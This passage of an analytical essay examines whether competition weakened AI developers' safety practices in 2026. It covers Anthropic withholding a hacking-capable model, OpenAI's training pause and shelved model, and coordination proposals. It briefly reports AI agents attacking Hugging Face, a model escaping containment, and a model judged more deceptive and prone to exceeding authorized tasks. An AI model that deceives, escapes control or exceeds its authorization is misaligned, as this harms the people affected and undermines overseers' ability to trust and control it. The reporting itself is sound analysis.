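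Governments may have contributed both as regulators and as customers. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks. In California, a company can face penalties for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to avoid promises it might later regret. This explains Anthropic's change only partly at most, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with such laws. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026. Military contracts bring in money, but officials also want the technology for their own reasons, and the reversal alone doesn't show which mattered more.

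The evidence is therefore strongest that rivalry weakened developers' promises about future safety practice. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI gave testers less time in 2024 and 2025, and some evidence that competition was the reason. It is much less clear that its models became more dangerous as a result, because nobody outside the company knows what longer tests would have found.

### The fall in share prices as a test

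AI share prices, including Anthropic's, fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If the prospect of large profits makes developers careless, they should have tested more once investors expected smaller profits. If a shortage of money makes them careless, they should have tested less. If close rivalry is the main cause, a fall that hit all of them equally should have changed very little.

A researcher could compare developers that depend on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google, which can pay for AI research from its advertising profits. Useful measures would include how many days outside testers had with each model, how long after release its safety report appeared, and how much computing power safety teams received. Of these, outsiders can usually see only when the report appeared.

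It is too early for anyone to have done this well. By early December only about two months had passed, and each company releases only a few major models in that time. The latest independent ratings don't cover the period, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. The attack on Hugging Face and several public resignations came before the autumn, and they could have made developers more careful whatever happened to their share prices. Share prices can also fall because investors expect smaller profits or stricter regulation, or because money has become harder to raise, and each cause could affect safety differently.

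## What AI developers' acts of restraint show

If developers always put winning the market before safety, they would almost never give up money or time to be careful. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back valuable products or slowed their work, and gave safety as the reason. How much each decision shows about the developer's priorities depends on how much money or time the developer gave up, whether outsiders could check the stated reason, and whether rivals did the same.

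### A model that Anthropic kept from the public

In April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organizations could use it, through a program called Project Glasswing, to secure their software.

Anthropic gave up general sales of the model only briefly. On June 9 it launched a model of the same class for everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A developer that keeps a model from customers for two months loses revenue, but it can still use the model in its own research, so it doesn't necessarily fall behind in building the next one.

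Outsiders could partly check Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore real, though perhaps narrower than it first sounded. Holding the model back also had commercial advantages, since it advertised what the model could do and reduced the chance that Anthropic would be blamed for a serious attack.

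There is little sign that rivals copied this voluntarily. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI went further in August and slowed the training of new models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, not just before release.

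OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company paused some training again in September.

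The August pause set OpenAI back, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, but he thought the pause would delay later models. OpenAI's executives did not estimate how long that delay would be, according to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

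The timing makes the pause look more costly. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter. 刘 reported that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. A company in that position has good reason both to hurry and to want an excuse. Online commenters suggested that other labs might start to cite safety when a training run went badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell that excuse from a real concern.

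The pause also followed an accident that OpenAI might have prevented. Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that the company already had tools for detecting what a model was trying to do, but hadn't used them in the test that led to the attack because it had underestimated the system. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. The pause is therefore better evidence that an embarrassing accident can slow a developer down than that a developer will slow down early enough to prevent one.

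In September, a month after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic still had not paused or slowed its own work, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026).

### A shelved model and a postponed listing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. Altman told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes means not training a model, and that OpenAI had to be able to make very confident safety claims.

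OpenAI gave up a planned release but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults, since a company that gives work to an AI agent doesn't want it to lie or exceed its instructions. A developer that cared only about profit might therefore have shelved the model too. The case shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop one to protect people who aren't its customers. Rivals had nothing to copy, because the faults were in one company's model.

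Postponing its stock-market listing may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. In September Altman put the listing off until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions." At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, it was already reported to be considering a delay until 2027 in the hope of a higher valuation. A listing would also have drawn attention to its operating loss, which reached $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

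Staying private could still be good for safety, because it spares OpenAI the pressure to meet analysts' forecasts. Anthropic, by contrast, listed in November. Its shares soon fell below the offer price, so it isn't clear that OpenAI lost anything by waiting.

These decisions refute the strongest version of the gold-rush argument, that developers never let safety delay a product. But the delays that outsiders can measure lasted weeks or a couple of months, and OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold only after its models had attacked another company.

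### Calls to slow down together

Developers have been bolder about what they would do if their competitors did the same. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said, "I would prefer that," but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither man gave up anything by saying this, because nobody had offered such an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

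In September Amodei made a more specific proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He gave two reasons for favoring one now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a large group of agents could go wrong. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

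1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Musk replied, "Dario is right." *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He also wrote that slower progress would be worth it. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Google also backed a possible pause.

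OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's in-office evaluators within days, but Anthropic did not match OpenAI's training pause or its postponed listing. The measure that a rival copied most readily was therefore one that somewhat reduces a company's secrecy and convenience but doesn't by itself slow its research.

Evaluators with badges and laptops could still help later by giving firms prompt news about their rivals, which can help firms slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But the evaluators would need to be credible. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack and that Amodei suggested as an evaluator, has personal and financial ties to the industry that skeptics consider disqualifying. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution noted that until the companies settle and publish their commitments, the arrangement remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled."

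The second step has a legal obstacle, because competitors that agree to limit what they develop may violate antitrust law. Amodei therefore wanted the government to permit some forms of coordination. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. If he is right, the companies could already do more together than they have.

### An accord without a speed limit

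On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, work with an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Some of the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

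Trump called the Accord "morally binding," meaning that no law enforces it. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It does say that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility," as Basu reports.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pace the development of the most advanced models more generally. Such a law would bind every developer it covered, but the proposal was only an outline. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps toward following the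 other principles voluntarily. He still opposed stopping development altogether.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from Pachocki. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is roughly that of a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a minimum perplexity.

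Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected companies to respond with more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text. This is a serious objection, because a pace limit based on a poor measure of capability would slow only the companies that took it in good faith.

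By early December, none of these proposals for joint restraint bound anyone.

### A trap or a moat

One explanation for the calls is that developers are in a race that none can leave on its own. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A company would want this if it preferred to be careful but feared losing to a less careful rival.

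Critics think the leading labs want to protect their position. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by those labs could preserve their lead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the companies were trying to turn a temporary lead into "lasting institutional barriers." Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies could afford more tests and audits, while newcomers would struggle to.

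In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, an article in the American technology press, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models weaken their commercial advantage. Anyone can download and adapt these models. According to a report from spring 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

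A slowdown could also benefit the labs in other ways. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, EconoTimes' republication of an article from The Conversation, suggests that it could head off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. It could also give the labs time to earn back what they have spent, or a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. The last suggestion now seems less plausible, since both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models within two months.

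Many of the critics have interests too. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. Aidan Gomez, who objected that a few powerful labs would set the limits for everyone, runs Cohere, a smaller competitor. Having an interest doesn't make the critics wrong or Amodei insincere. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business.

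The two explanations lead to different predictions on some points and the same prediction on others.

| Question | If developers want to escape a race | If leaders want to protect their position |
|---|---|---|
| What do they do before there is a rule? | Keep racing | Keep racing |
| Which rules do they favor? | Rules that limit their own fastest work | Rules that are expensive for smaller rivals |
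| Who supports a slowdown? | The leader and its closest rivals | Mainly companies that are already ahead |
| What do they do if the government prefers self-regulation? | Keep asking for a binding rule | Accept it, unless a law would hurt rivals more |

Critics most often point out that Anthropic kept racing. While Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was preparing to go public and had signed contracts for computing power, including $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. But a company trapped in a race would do the same until its rivals agreed to slow down. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve customers, so the contracts don't show how fast it means to develop new models. This evidence weakens any claim that Anthropic puts caution first regardless of what its rivals do, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

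The rules themselves are more informative. A limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would mainly restrict the few companies close to building self-improving AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would do little to burden small competitors. Compulsory audits and evaluators fit the critics' explanation better, because a small company would pay proportionally more for them. Amodei's support for chip export controls fits both explanations. The controls would handicap Chinese competitors, but a developer that feared being overtaken during a slowdown would want them for that reason alone.

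The list of supporters is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to lock in its lead. OpenAI was well behind Anthropic in revenue, and Musk's xAI was also trying to catch up, yet both Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei. Companies that expected a slowdown to keep them in second or third place would be expected to object. The three companies might still have united against cheaper models from outside the group. That motive is less obvious for Anthropic, whose sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July despite Chinese competition.

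The dip in stock markets on the Monday after Amodei's first essay doesn't show whether investors expected Anthropic and OpenAI to gain or lose from a slowdown, because neither company had public shares at the time.

### Washington's refusal

The Trump administration's opposition is the most useful evidence for distinguishing the two explanations. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and said the United States was "leading by a lot." A week earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump didn't want to cooperate much further, saying, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A large lead leaves room for caution in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Trump treated it as a reason to avoid limits.

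The administration has still constrained developers when it wanted to. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare. Unlike the voluntary proposals, the order was binding, but it applied to only one developer, so it wasn't a common rule.

Two months after the Accord, which let the industry supervise itself, Amodei asked for binding legislation, although his earlier calls had made him a target for Trump's supporters. This counts against the suggestion that Anthropic wanted a voluntary slowdown to head off regulation, because a company that only wanted to avoid strict laws should have been content with the Accord. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic wanted regulation that would hurt smaller rivals more than itself.

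But the opposition in Washington also makes such requests less risky, because a company can ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect Congress and the president to pass, then blame the government for its own decision to keep racing. Since September, a company's public support for a common rule has therefore been weaker evidence of its intentions than it would be if a bill were close to passing.

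A bill that limited only the most powerful models and exempted smaller developers would be a better test of a company's motives. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would oppose the exemption, while one that mainly feared its closest rivals could accept it, because a developer far behind is no threat during a slowdown. The test would still not distinguish the two motives in the case of strong Chinese developers, since a company with either motive would want the limits to cover them.
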